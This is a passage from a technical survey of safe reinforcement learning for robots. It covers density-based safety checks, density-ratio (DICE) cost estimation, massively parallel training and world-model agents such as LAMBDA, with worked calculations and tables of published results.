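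A simple search still compares each planned end state with every stored one. If a planner tests 500 action sequences with 20 simulations each against 5,000 stored states, it computes 50 million distances per round of planning. Each successful run adds more stored states. Search trees can skip most of these comparisons when a state has only a few dimensions, but they help less as dimensions increase.

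SAVED needed little data. On four simulated navigation tasks, it never broke a constraint, while a version of SAC with the same demonstrations didn't complete any of the tasks in its first 100 runs. On a physical surgical robot learning to tie a knot, SAVED succeeded in over 75% of its first 50 training runs, which took about an hour. The alternatives succeeded in less than 5%. During training, SAVED occasionally broke its constraint, which was to stay within a narrow tube around the demonstrated path. After training, it tied the knot in 20 out of 20 attempts and needed about 22 steps for the learned part of the motion, compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

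The density model accounts for only part of SAVED's performance, because SAVED also plans with a learned dynamics model. Without the density check, success fell sharply on the navigation tasks with obstacles but did not change on a simple arm-reaching task. SAC found better final solutions than SAVED on both simulated robot-arm tasks when it had 10,000 runs to learn from.

The results also depend on α. When it was too small, the robot could barely explore, and when it was too large, the robot entered unsafe areas early in training. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned it by hand and used values from 0.05 to 15 on different tasks. On a physical robot, finding the right value could take several unsafe runs.

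### Familiar states that lead to unfamiliar ones

A simpler safeguard, which requires every state in a short plan to have high density, can fail when familiar states lead to danger. For example, a robot's data might include many fast approaches to a ledge, with every recording stopping just before it. The safeguard would allow the approach because every step is familiar, and by the time the robot ran out of familiar actions, it would be moving too fast to stop.

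Explicit safety constraints have the same problem, since a robot skidding toward an obstacle hasn't violated one yet. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set, which contains the states where the constraints hold now, from a policy's feasible set, which contains the states from which they will continue to hold under that policy.

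Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, build this foresight into the density itself. Let E(s, a) = −log P(s, a), which is large for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. Their model, G, gives the least familiar point the agent will have to pass through, assuming it chooses its later actions as well as possible:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of E(s_t, a_t).

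If G is at most −log c, some sequence of later actions keeps the density at or above c forever. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a resting point.

The agent can learn G from stored data in much the same way as a critic, by repeating the update

G(s, a) ← max(E(s, a), γ min over a′ of G(s′, a′)).

The Lyapunov density model's update keeps the worse of the present value and the best available future value, whereas a reward critic adds the present reward to the predicted future reward. Higher values are worse here. Suppose γ = 1, the present action has E = 2, and the two possible next actions have G = 7 and G = 9, so the updated value is 7. With a threshold of 5, a plain density model would allow the action because E is only 2, but a Lyapunov density model would forbid it because the updated value is 7.

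This takes no extra environment steps, but it can take a lot of extra training. Using 8.5 million recorded steps from a simulated one-legged hopper, Kang and colleagues trained a normalizing flow for 150,000 updates to estimate the density, then trained G and its policy for 3 million. For a simulated lunar lander, they trained the flow for 150,000 updates and G and its policy for 500,000. For a blood-glucose task, they trained the flow for 500,000 updates and G for only 200,000.

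The extra training reduces the computation needed for each decision, because the planner can plan just one step ahead and use G to account for later steps. Planning further ahead with an ordinary density model isn't a reliable substitute. Kang and colleagues prove that for any planning horizon there is a problem in which a density limit leads the agent to states outside its data, even if the planner uses the exact dynamics and density.

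On all three tasks, planning with G earned more reward than planning with a plain density limit or with a limit on disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models. The threshold mattered here too. With a loose threshold the hopper fell over, and with a very strict one it stayed in familiar states by standing still, so it didn't reach the goal.

For the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues assigned an artificially low density to states in which a run had ended early, such as falls. These results therefore depend on information about failures as well as on density. The guarantee assumes an exact G and a system without randomness, so a learned G on a real robot can only approximate that guarantee.

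### Densities over actions

A density over actions can speed up learning by narrowing what the agent tries. An earlier method, PARROT, trains a normalizing flow on old data to turn a random vector z and the current camera image into a useful action. On a new task, the agent learns to choose z rather than motor commands directly. Since most values of z produce a sensible movement, even an untrained agent makes some progress.

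Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) found in *SAFER* that PARROT, a flow model, can encourage unsafe behaviour. They trained it only on safe, successful actions, and it still gave many unsafe actions a high density. Unsafe actions were unfamiliar to the model, and deep generative models sometimes assign a higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to their training data.

Their method, SAFER, therefore trains the flow on unsafe actions as well. Apart from a regularising term, it maximises

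log p(a_safe | s, c) − λ log p(a_unsafe | s, c),

where λ sets the weight of the unsafe examples. The variable c is a code of eight numbers that a second network infers from the last 16 camera images. It can carry information that the current image lacks, such as the position of an object that has gone out of view. SAFER then restricts z to a range around zero, where the most likely actions are. Slack and colleagues set the range so that at most 15% of the recorded actions inside it were unsafe.

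The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. Each agent trained for 50,000 steps on each of six tasks. The table gives the average success rate and the total number of violations across the six tasks.

| Method | What the flow learned from | Success rate | Violations in 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No flow | 0.4% | 9,656 |
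| PARROT | Safe, successful actions | 15.8% | 10,539 |
| PARROT with a context code | Safe, successful actions | 12.7% | 18,481 |
| SAFER | Safe and unsafe actions | 60.6% | 2,840 |

PARROT learned faster than SAC but had slightly more violations, most of them on a single task. SAFER had 71% fewer violations than SAC. Its success rate ranged from 21% on the hardest task to 89% on the easiest.

The step counts leave out the pretraining. Slack and colleagues first collected at least a million steps from 40 grasping tasks, at least 20 times as many as an agent then used on a new task. They labelled each step for safety and success, and trained the flow for 500,000 updates. SAC had no pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that SAFER needs less data overall. The pretraining makes sense if the flow is then used for many similar tasks.

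The violation counts also leave out the unsafe actions in the pretraining data. These actions do no harm in a simulator, but pretraining for a physical robot would require records of earlier accidents or a simulator good enough to produce such data.

### Densities of future states

A density model can also predict where a system will be, without treating familiar states as safe. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) assumes that the designer knows which region is safe but not how the system moves, for instance because of wind. A control here is a complete steering plan described by a few numbers θ. The method needs at least one safe control to start with.

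At each iteration, their method runs one control several times and uses a kernel density estimate to find p_θ(t, x), the density of the system's state x at time t. The probability that the system is safe at that time is the part of the density inside the safe region:

s(θ, t) = ∫ p_θ(t, x) dx, taken over the safe region.

Kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value from measurements at similar points, extends these estimates to controls the system hasn't tried. It also gives an uncertainty, σ, that grows with distance from the data. A new control qualifies only if the estimated safety minus a multiple of σ stays above 1 − ε for the whole run, and if the run is likely to end somewhere the system can be reset. The method tries the most uncertain qualifying control because it can learn the most from the result.

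Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle moving on a plane with random disturbances. On an Apple M3 Pro, 1,000 iterations took 32 minutes, or about 1.9 seconds each. Predicting the density over a grid of 2,500 points took about 10 seconds for each control and time. A robot that acts ten times a second couldn't recompute the whole grid between actions, although checking a single safety probability takes much less work. The number of operations needed to fit the regression directly grows with the cube of the number of iterations, so with ten times as many iterations, that step would take 1,000 times as long.

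Strict safety limits also kept the model from learning much about the full range of controls. With ε = 0.1, the mean squared error of its safety predictions was 0.70, which is very large for a probability, compared with 0.002 when exploration had no safety limit. This is probably because this kind of regression predicts values near zero far from its data, so the model rates most untried controls as unsafe. These errors are cautious, but they rule out many safe controls.

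The safety guarantee applies to each moment separately. With ε = 0.1, the system has at most a 10% chance of being outside the safe region at any given time, but more than 10% of runs can leave it at some point if different runs leave at different times. Brogat-Motte and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other safe reinforcement learning methods or tried it on a physical system.

### Where density misleads

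A low-density state can still be safe. An empty corner of the floor may be unfamiliar only because the robot has had no reason to go there. If a density limit keeps it out, the robot never collects the data that would show the corner is safe. SAVED reduces this problem by letting the robot cross unfamiliar ground on the way to a familiar state, but the corner stays off limits if it is too far from every stored state.

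A state can have high density and still be unsafe. A density fitted to everything the robot has done would be high in a danger zone where it often gets stuck. SAVED avoids this by storing only successful runs, but a single success is enough for a state to be stored. If the robot reaches the goal from a certain state only 20% of the time, the chance that the state counts as safe after ten independent visits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With the kernel, every state within α of a stored state also counts as safe. These states may include some on the far side of a thin obstacle, so SAVED needs a separate obstacle check.

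Density models can lose a lot of accuracy in high dimensions. Suppose each state variable runs from 0 to 1, and the robot has stored 5,000 states with a top-hat kernel of width α = 0.1. In two dimensions, each stored state covers about 3% of the space, so 5,000 can easily cover all of it. In six dimensions, each covers about 0.0005%, so all 5,000 cover at most 2.6%. In 16 dimensions, they cover less than one part in eight trillion. Covering the whole 16-dimensional space would require an α of at least 0.64, and then states that differ by more than half the full range of a variable could count as neighbours.

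Real robots do better than this because their states don't fill the whole space. A successful run follows a narrow path, so the store only has to cover the states near such paths. SAVED worked on tasks with fewer than 17 dimensions, and Thananjeyan and colleagues expected to need a different kind of density estimate for higher-dimensional tasks.

The guarantee that Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove has a similar limit. It requires about N^((2ν + n)/(2ν − n)) runs of each control, ignoring constants and logarithms, where N is the number of iterations, n is the number of state dimensions and ν measures how smooth the system's behaviour is. With N = 1,000 and ν = 10, that is about 4,600 runs per control in two dimensions and a billion in ten. Smoother systems need fewer runs. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee would not apply.

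### Learned latent spaces

Camera images make the problem of dimension much worse. Even a 48-by-48-pixel colour image contains 6,912 numbers, and the distance between two images is a poor guide to whether the robot is in the same situation in both. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a successor to SAVED, first trains a variational autoencoder to compress each image into 32 numbers, called its latent code. The robot then plans entirely in this latent space.

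LS3 also replaces the kernel density estimate with a classifier, f, which estimates whether a state belongs to the safe set. Its training target for a state s_t is

max(1 if s_t belongs to a successful run and 0 otherwise, γ f(s_{t+1})).

The second term gives credit to a state that leads to a safe one, even if the run later failed for another reason. The classifier is a network of fixed size, so a query takes the same time however many states the robot has stored. But it needs examples from both inside and outside the safe set, whereas a kernel density estimate can work from successes alone.

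Wilcox and colleagues used three simulated tasks to compare LS3 with a version without a safe set. The figures are shares of all training runs.

| Task | Success, with safe set | Success, without | Violations, with safe set | Violations, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Pushing three blocks | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

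The safe set made learning more reliable on every task, but on two of them about one run in ten still broke a constraint. On the pushing task, a version of SAC trained from demonstrations had violations in only 3.3% of runs. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to its lower success rate of 42.5%, which meant it spent less time near the states where violations happen. LS3 also learned to route a cable around an obstacle on a physical surgical robot, and it broke constraints less often than the two alternatives, neither of which learned the task.

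However, compression can remove details that matter for safety. An autoencoder learns to rebuild whole images, so it may lose a small object that affects only a few pixels. A safe image and an unsafe one can then have almost the same code, and no density model or classifier working on the codes can separate them. An unfamiliar image can also receive a code close to those of familiar images.

More recent work keeps the latent space but estimates danger directly. A latent safety filter learns, inside a world model, how close the robot is to the point where it can't avoid failure, and learns a backup policy that steers away from that point. The filter can then protect a robot running any other policy. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many possible constraints by treating images from the world model's training data as examples of what to avoid, so a user can set a new constraint with a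 single picture. Familiarity still matters for these filters because they learn from a world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses failures that lie outside the training data.

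## Limits on state density and density-ratio corrections

A policy's state density measures how often the policy visits each state. A designer can limit this density directly, which mainly gives finer control over behaviour. A designer can also use the ratio between the policy's density and the density of stored data to estimate the policy's safety cost without running it, which can save environment steps.

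### Limits on how often a policy visits each state

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the density of a state s under a policy π as its expected discounted number of visits:

ρ(s) = Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s).

The agent maximises expected reward subject to

ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρ_max(s) for every state s.

An ordinary CMDP is a special case, because expected safety cost equals Σ ρ(s) c(s). Density limits can also express requirements that a limit on a single total can't. In one of Qin and colleagues' tasks, electric cars cross a map of Manhattan with 137 charging stations, each with limited space. A limit on the total number of charging cars would allow a queue at one station while others stood empty.

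Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Estimate ρ. With a finite number of states, this means counting discounted visits. With continuous states, it takes a kernel density estimate.
3. Update two multipliers for each state. The one for the upper limit changes by σ₊(s) ← max(0, σ₊(s) + α(ρ(s) − ρ_max(s))), and σ₋(s) does the same for the lower limit.
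4. Replace the reward r with r + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s).
5. Improve the policy on the new reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose a doorway has an upper limit of 2, the policy's density there is 5, and α = 0.1. Then σ₊ rises by 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3, and the reward for each step there falls by 0.3. This is the Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier for each state. For continuous state spaces, Qin and colleagues store multipliers at sampled states and interpolate between them.

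Changing the reward works because densities and value functions are two ways of adding up the same total. Suppose a robot starts in state A, moves to state B and stays there. It earns 0 in A and 1 per step in B, and γ = 0.9. A value function adds up the rewards that follow each state, so B is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Densities count visits: ρ(A) = 1 and ρ(B) = 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which gives a total reward of 1 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 again. In general,

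Σ φ(s) V(s) = Σ ρ(s) r(s),

where φ is the distribution of starting states and V(s) is the expected future reward from s. A penalty of σ₊ per unit of density in B lowers the total by σ₊ρ(B), and so does subtracting σ₊ from the reward in B. The algorithm that improves the policy therefore never has to handle a density. Qin and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same optimal policy once the multipliers are right. They also prove that the loop ends near the optimum if each policy improvement is slightly imperfect.

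In the Manhattan task, averaged over ten trials, this method kept the number of cars at each station within its limit, while CPO and two other safe methods exceeded some limits. It also earned the most reward. The other methods needed the density limits converted into limits on expected safety cost, so the comparison partly depends on that conversion. On two Safety Gym tasks, where the original limit was already on safety cost, the method still generally earned more reward than the others while staying within the limit.

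The published running times are a poor guide to how much computation density estimation needs, because they come from a delivery network with 100 stops, where estimating density only meant counting visits to each stop. The algorithm took between 4 and 154 seconds, depending on how often vans had to visit each stop. A random search for good multipliers took 162 seconds on the easiest version and reached the ten-minute time limit on the other two. With continuous states, 20,000 recorded steps and multipliers at 2,000 sampled states, a simple kernel density estimate would need 40 million kernel evaluations in every loop. The designer can reduce the problem by limiting the density of one important variable, as Qin and colleagues did in a motor-control task when they limited only how often the motor ran hot.

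Density limits don't reduce the number of environment steps by themselves, because each loop needs fresh data from the current policy. They also don't guarantee safety during training, and Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations in early iterations. More recent theory treats such limits as one case of a broader problem whose objective can be any concave function of how often the agent visits each state and action. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) includes density limits as quadratic penalties, which discourage violations but don't rule them out.

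### Estimating safety cost from another policy's data

Data from an old policy show how often that policy met danger, and a new policy may go to different places. The density ratio corrects for the difference:

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

Here d^π is the new policy's density over state-action pairs, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1, and d^D is each pair's share of the data. The average of w(s, a) c(s, a) over the data equals the new policy's average discounted safety cost per step.

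In the example with states A and B, d^π is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. If the old data contain equal numbers of steps in each state, the ratios are 0.2 and 1.8. If B is unsafe, half of the recorded steps are unsafe, but weighting each step by its ratio gives an unsafe fraction of 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, which is correct for the new policy.

An older correction multiplies the ratios of action probabilities along a whole trajectory. If every recorded action is 10% more likely under the new policy, the weight after 100 steps is about 13,800, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. Estimating d^π and d^D separately and dividing them is also unreliable, because a small error in a low density causes a large error in the ratio.

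DICE methods, short for distribution correction estimation, avoid both problems by using a flow identity. Every visit to a state either starts a run or follows an earlier visit somewhere, so

d^π(s′, a′) = π(a′|s′) × [(1 − γ) φ(s′) + γ Σ d^π(s, a) P(s′|s, a)],

where the sum covers all previous states and actions and P is the probability of moving to s′. Replacing d^π with w × d^D leaves w as the only unknown. The stored data provide samples of everything else, as long as they also include starting states.

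Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, turn this identity into a training objective. They learn a function ν, define x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E(ν(s′, a′)), and minimise

½ E_D(x(s, a)²) − (1 − γ) E(ν(s₀, a₀)).

The first average is over the data, and the second is over starting states s₀, with actions from the new policy. This second average equals the average of x under the new policy, because the −γν term at each step cancels the ν term at the next, leaving only the term from the start of the run. The first term therefore pulls x toward zero in proportion to d^D, and the second pushes it up in proportion to d^π. They balance where x × d^D = d^π, so x is the density ratio. In the example, the minimum is at ν(A) = 16.4 and ν(B) = 18, which gives the correct ratios, x(A) = 16.4 − 0.9 × 18 = 0.2 and x(B) = 18 − 0.9 × 18 = 1.8.

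The method doesn't need to know which policies collected the data, so a designer can pool records from many sources. It can also evaluate a series of new policies without new environment steps, though each evaluation takes further training. On two control tasks, Nachum and colleagues got accurate estimates of average reward, especially when the policy that collected the data resembled the one being evaluated. On the harder task, an earlier ratio method was too unstable to learn.

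### Missing coverage and unstable training

A density ratio can't correct for states missing from the data. If the records in the example contained only state A, the ratio for B would be 0.9 divided by zero. The unsafe steps in B would never enter the average, so the estimated safety cost would be 0 instead of 0.9. Nachum and colleagues therefore assume that the data cover every state and action the new policy can reach. This assumption is hard to defend in safe reinforcement learning, because careful data collection avoids dangerous states.

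Training can also fail when the data are good. If the environment is random, a single recorded next state gives a biased estimate of the squared term in DualDICE's objective. DualDICE avoids this bias by adding a second network, which learns the density ratio by maximising an objective that the first network minimises. Training two networks against each other may not converge. Larger networks can represent the ratio more accurately but make this optimisation harder.

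DualDICE also requires γ to be less than 1. *GenDICE* (2020) removes that restriction, but *GradientDICE* (2020) gives an example with one state and two actions in which GenDICE's training can get stuck. The correct ratio is 1 for both actions, but every gradient is 0 at a point where both ratios are 0, so training stops if it reaches that point.

### COptiDICE and learning from fixed data

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) uses density ratios to learn a safe policy from a fixed dataset, with no new environment steps. The algorithm solves for the ratio w that maximises expected reward, subject to the safety limit and the flow identity, with a penalty for moving far from the data. In principle, this is a single convex minimisation, whereas a typical Lagrangian method has to train a critic, a policy and a multiplier with three different objectives. COptiDICE then trains a policy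 to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by w.

Lee and colleagues found that policies trained to keep the estimated safety cost below the limit often exceeded it when run, because the estimate contains errors. COptiDICE therefore keeps a pessimistic estimate below the limit instead. It calculates this estimate by reweighting the records to make the safety cost as high as possible while keeping the reweighted data close to the original. On small random problems with a limit of 0.1, where the old policy had a safety cost of 0.11, only the pessimistic version generally stayed within the limit.

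COptiDICE did less well on a larger benchmark. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on 38 tasks from three suites. COptiDICE's average safety cost was between 1.5 and 1.8 times the limit in each suite.

Kim and colleagues also examined a popular way to stabilise DICE training, which leaves out part of the gradient. It improves reward, but the resulting ratio compares only the probabilities of actions within each state and no longer reflects how often the policy reaches that state. For example, a slight preference for turning left may take a robot to a different part of the floor, even though the ratio of action probabilities stays close to 1 all the way. Their method, CORSDICE, does extra training to recover the missing ratio between states. It was the only method to stay within the limit on all 38 tasks.

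### Thousands of simulations with short rollouts

When a simulator is very fast, an agent may finish training sooner by using more simulated steps. A graphics processor or similar chip can run thousands of simulations at once, and an on-policy agent can update its policy after only a few steps in each, called a rollout.

If rollouts are short and all the simulations start together, each batch covers only one part of the run, and the agent may forget how to handle that part while it learns another. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this by starting the simulations at different points in the run. For a robot arm learning to stack cubes, using more than about 1,000 simulations didn't speed up training with ordinary resets, but with staggered resets training time kept falling up to the largest number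 they tried, over 6,000. Staggering made little difference for a walking humanoid, probably because humanoids fall, and so restart, at different times anyway.

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, show that short rollouts also make safe agents rely on outdated safety measurements. Their navigation tasks allow 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000, but each update uses only ten steps from each simulation. If all the simulations start together, they finish a run only once every 100 updates. Until then, the agent has to rely on the number of unsafe steps in the last finished run, which came from policies it has since replaced.

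Lim and Yoo divide the simulations into 100 groups, which start at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 990. With 2,000 simulations, each group has 20. The current policy then produces ten-step pieces that together cover all 1,000 steps of a run in every batch. A simulation that ends early stays frozen until its group restarts. This wastes some computation but keeps the batch the same size, which suits the hardware.

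They tried two ways to estimate safety cost from these pieces. For the sampled-cost estimate, they averaged the number of unsafe steps in each group and added up the 100 averages. If the groups average 0.25 unsafe steps each, the estimate is 25. For the critic-value estimate, they averaged the cost critic's predictions over all the states in the batch and compared the result with a limit on the same scale.

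### The tightened limit

Either estimate can be too low, so Lim and Yoo add two safety margins:

estimated safety cost + β + ε ≤ limit.

The finite-sample term, β, allows for chance:

β = √(2S² log(2/δ) / E) + 7R log(2/δ) / (3(E − 1)).

E is the number of simulations, S is the standard deviation of the estimates from each simulation, R is the largest value one of these estimates can take, and δ is the accepted probability that the margin is too small, here 0.05. For the sampled-cost estimate, each simulation's estimate is 100 times its number of unsafe steps, so R is 1,000. If S were 100, the margin β would be about 10.4 with 2,000 simulations and 4.1 with 8,000. The agent would have to aim for a safety cost of 14.6 with 2,000 simulations, but could aim for 20.9 with 8,000.

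The other term, ε, corrects for the states in which the pieces begin. A group of simulations at step 500 has been through 50 policy updates, so older policies helped determine its current states. Lim and Yoo's estimator, PIS-DICE, trains two networks to estimate how much more or less likely each of these states is under the current policy than under the policies that led to it. If weighting by this ratio raises the estimated safety cost, ε tightens the limit by the difference plus an allowance for chance.

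Lim and Yoo rebuilt the Safety Gym robots Point and Car in a faster simulator. The table shows their results for CPO, averaged over the last ten updates and eight random seeds. The safety limit is 25.

| Resets | Estimate of safety cost | Tightened | Simulations | Point: reward | Point: safety cost | Car: reward | Car: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Last finished run | No | 2,000 | 15.1 | 55.5 | 29.1 | 65.9 |
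| Staggered | Sampled cost | No | 2,000 | 14.6 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 28.6 |
| Staggered | Sampled cost | Yes | 2,000 | 7.6 | 13.9 | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| Staggered | Sampled cost | No | 8,000 | 21.2 | 27.0 | 32.2 | 26.5 |
| Staggered | Sampled cost | Yes | 8,000 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Staggered | Critic value | Yes | 8,000 | 20.6 | 26.9 | 31.2 | 26.4 |

For Point, safety cost fell from 55.5 with ordinary resets to 21.2 with 8,000 staggered simulations, sampled costs and a tightened limit. Most of this drop came from staggering and the up-to-date estimate it makes possible, which lowered the safety cost to 27.1 with only 2,000 simulations. Tightening then brought it below the limit. Tightening cut the reward by almost half with 2,000 simulations, but by only 11% with 8,000.

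The critic-value estimate was less reliable. With 8,000 simulations, it left both robots slightly over the limit even after tightening, because β doesn't allow for errors in the critic.

Lim and Yoo also tested the two margins separately, using sampled costs. With 2,000 simulations, β alone reduced safety cost from 27.1 to 17.4, while ε alone reduced it to 25.8. With 8,000, β alone reduced it from 27.0 to 22.7, and ε alone had no effect. The density-ratio estimator therefore contributed little. CPO's small policy updates may have kept the starting states close to those the current policy would reach. Lim and Yoo suggest testing the estimator on tasks where the mismatch is larger. The estimator also added little computation, since the two margins together lengthened Point's training by about 1% with 8,000 simulations.

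### More samples in less time

This approach saves time by using more samples. After the same number of environment steps, Lim and Yoo's standard setup, with fewer simulations and full-length runs, generally earned more reward. But 8,000 parallel simulations reached a similar reward in much less time and complied with the limit better. The pattern was the same for CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. On a walking task with a simulated four-legged robot, Laikago, 4,000 simulations roughly matched the standard setup's reward and 8,000 exceeded it.

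Adding simulations also worked better than lengthening rollouts. For Point, 2,000 simulations with 40-step rollouts produce as many steps per update as 8,000 with 10-step rollouts. With tightening, the longer rollouts lowered the reward from 18.8 to 16.4 and increased training time by 24%. More simulations give more independent estimates, which reduces β.

All of this requires a fast simulator. With 8,000 simulations, 500 updates use 40 million environment steps. One physical robot taking ten steps a second would need 46 days to collect that many.

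## World models: training a safe policy on imagined experience

An agent without a fast simulator can learn a world model from its own experience and practise inside the model. Each real step supports thousands of imagined ones, so the agent needs fewer real steps. But it needs far more computation per real step, and it can learn to avoid only the dangers that its model predicts.

### The training loop

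Most of these agents repeat the same loop:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, usually for one run, and the agent stores the observations, actions, rewards and safety costs.
2. The agent fits the world model to stored sequences, so that the model predicts the next observation, reward and safety cost.
3. Starting from stored states, the policy takes imagined steps inside the model, often 15 in a row.
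4. The reward critic and the cost critic learn from the imagined sequences, and the policy changes to earn more predicted reward within the safety limit.
5. After a number of these updates, the policy returns to the real environment.

When the observations are camera images, the model works in a latent space, as LS3 does. A recurrent network combines each image's latent code with a memory of earlier images. An imagined sequence consists of these codes, so the model can predict the future without generating images. Hafner and colleagues introduced this design, the recurrent state-space model, in 2019, and the Dreamer family of algorithms uses it.

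World-model agents use computation for fitting the model, generating imagined experience and, in some agents, planning. The first two stop when training ends, but planning continues for as long as the agent is in use.

### How errors in the model can hide danger

A policy trained in a world model learns to do well in that model. If the model wrongly shows a gap between two obstacles, the policy may learn to drive through it. Training tends to produce policies that exploit such errors, because an imagined shortcut with no predicted safety violations looks better than any real route.

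A world model can easily miss rare safety costs. Suppose a robot spends 30 of every 1,000 steps in danger zones, and its model recognises 20 of them. The model is right on 99% of steps, yet it predicts that the robot stays within a limit of 25 when the robot actually exceeds it. The problem grows as the agent becomes safer, because unsafe steps make up less of its new data.

Small errors also add up over an imagined sequence. If each step adds a centimetre of error in the same direction, the imagined robot is 15 centimetres out of place after 15 steps, which may be enough to miss the edge of a danger zone. Shorter sequences reduce this error, but they leave more of the future for the critics to estimate, and the critics learned from the same model.

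### LAMBDA: optimism about reward, pessimism about safety cost

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova et al., 2022) describes LAMBDA, an early attempt to deal with these errors in agents that rely on camera images. LAMBDA trained on six Safety Gym tasks and gave unsafe steps extra weight when fitting its cost predictor, to help the model recognise danger.

A single model gives no measure of how reliable each prediction is, so LAMBDA keeps an approximate probability distribution over the model's weights. It builds this distribution with a method called SWAG, which records the average and spread of the weights as they move around good values during training. Each draw from the resulting Gaussian gives a slightly different model. SWAG takes less memory and computation than training several separate models.

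At each update, LAMBDA draws five models and runs the policy in each one from the same starting states. It then solves

max over π, max over p, of J_r(π, p), subject to max over p of J_c(π, p) ≤ d,

where p ranges over the plausible models. In practice, this means using the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five safety-cost estimates. Suppose the reward estimates are 12, 14, 15, 17 and 19, and the safety-cost estimates are 10, 14, 18, 22 and 31. LAMBDA uses 19 for reward and 31 for safety cost, even if they come from different models. The average safety cost, 19, would satisfy a limit of 25, but 31 doesn't, so the policy has to become more careful.

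Optimism about reward encourages exploration. Where the models' reward estimates differ, the highest one tends to be large, so the robot goes there and collects data that can narrow the difference. Pessimism about safety cost restrains the robot if even one model predicts too much danger. A version of LAMBDA that averaged the five models' estimates generally learned less safe and less rewarding policies, and it failed to learn a button-pressing task.

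This protection depends on the true dynamics being among the plausible models. All five draws come from training one network, so they can share its errors. If none of them can detect a certain kind of obstacle, all five will predict that it is harmless.

The table compares LAMBDA with three methods that don't learn a model. Plain PPO, which ignores safety, scores 1 on every measure. The second column leaves out the four-legged Doggo robot, on which LAMBDA scored 5.4 and the others scored below zero.

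| Method | Reward, six tasks | Reward without Doggo | Safety cost above the limit | Safety cost per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 1.53 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.47 |
| CPO | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

LAMBDA was the only method whose final policy met the limit on all six tasks, but its large lead in average reward comes from the Doggo task. On the other five tasks, CPO earned more reward but broke the limit on every one.

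LAMBDA was no safer per training step than the two Lagrangian methods. On the simplest task with the Point robot, it averaged 34 unsafe steps per 1,000 during training, above the limit of 25, although its final policy averaged only 11. But it trained for fewer steps, one or two million per task, whereas the standard runs of the other methods last 10 million, or 100 million for Doggo.

LAMBDA also failed to learn to push a box to a goal, because the box hid the goal from the camera. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. The other methods used a simulated distance sensor that sees through objects, so the box did not block their view of the goal.

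### Eighteen hours of computation for three hours of movement

One million steps of the Doggo robot equal about 167 minutes of real movement, by the estimate of As and colleagues. Training an agent for a million steps took them about 18 hours on one graphics processor, an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. Most of that time went into gradient steps, which took about half a second each. LAMBDA made 100 of them after every run of 1,000 environment steps:

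1,000 runs × 100 gradient steps × 0.5 s = 50,000 s ≈ 13.9 hours.

The other 4.1 hours, or about 15 seconds per run, have no published breakdown. Simulating the robot, rendering camera images and running test episodes all take time. Rounding could also explain some of the difference, since gradient steps of 0.65 seconds would account for all 18 hours.

Each gradient step is slow because it involves so much imagined experience. LAMBDA draws 32 stored sequences of 50 states, and from every state it imagines 15 steps in each of five models. This gives

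32 × 50 × 15 × 5 = 120,000 imagined steps per gradient step,

or 12 million per run. LAMBDA therefore imagines 12,000 steps for every real one, although its UTD ratio is only 0.1. An off-policy agent with a UTD ratio of 20 and batches of 256 uses 5,120 stored records per environment step. The UTD ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a world-model agent needs.

A physical Doggo taking 100 steps a second would finish each run in ten seconds, then wait at least 50 seconds for the updates. A robot taking ten steps a second would move for 100 seconds between the same updates, so it would spend most of its time moving. Faster computation would help the first robot much more than the second.

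The 167-minute estimate may be too low. It is based on one physics step of 0.01 seconds per environment step, but Safety Gym runs a varying number of physics steps between observations. The Doggo experiment also used two million steps, which doubles the movement time to about 5.6 hours even at 0.01 seconds per step.

### SafeDreamer: planning at every action or in the background

SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a later member of the Dreamer family. One of its variants plans before every action, using the constrained cross-entropy method:

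1. Encode the latest observation as a latent state.
2. Draw 500 sequences of 15 actions from a Gaussian distribution, and simulate each one in the world model.
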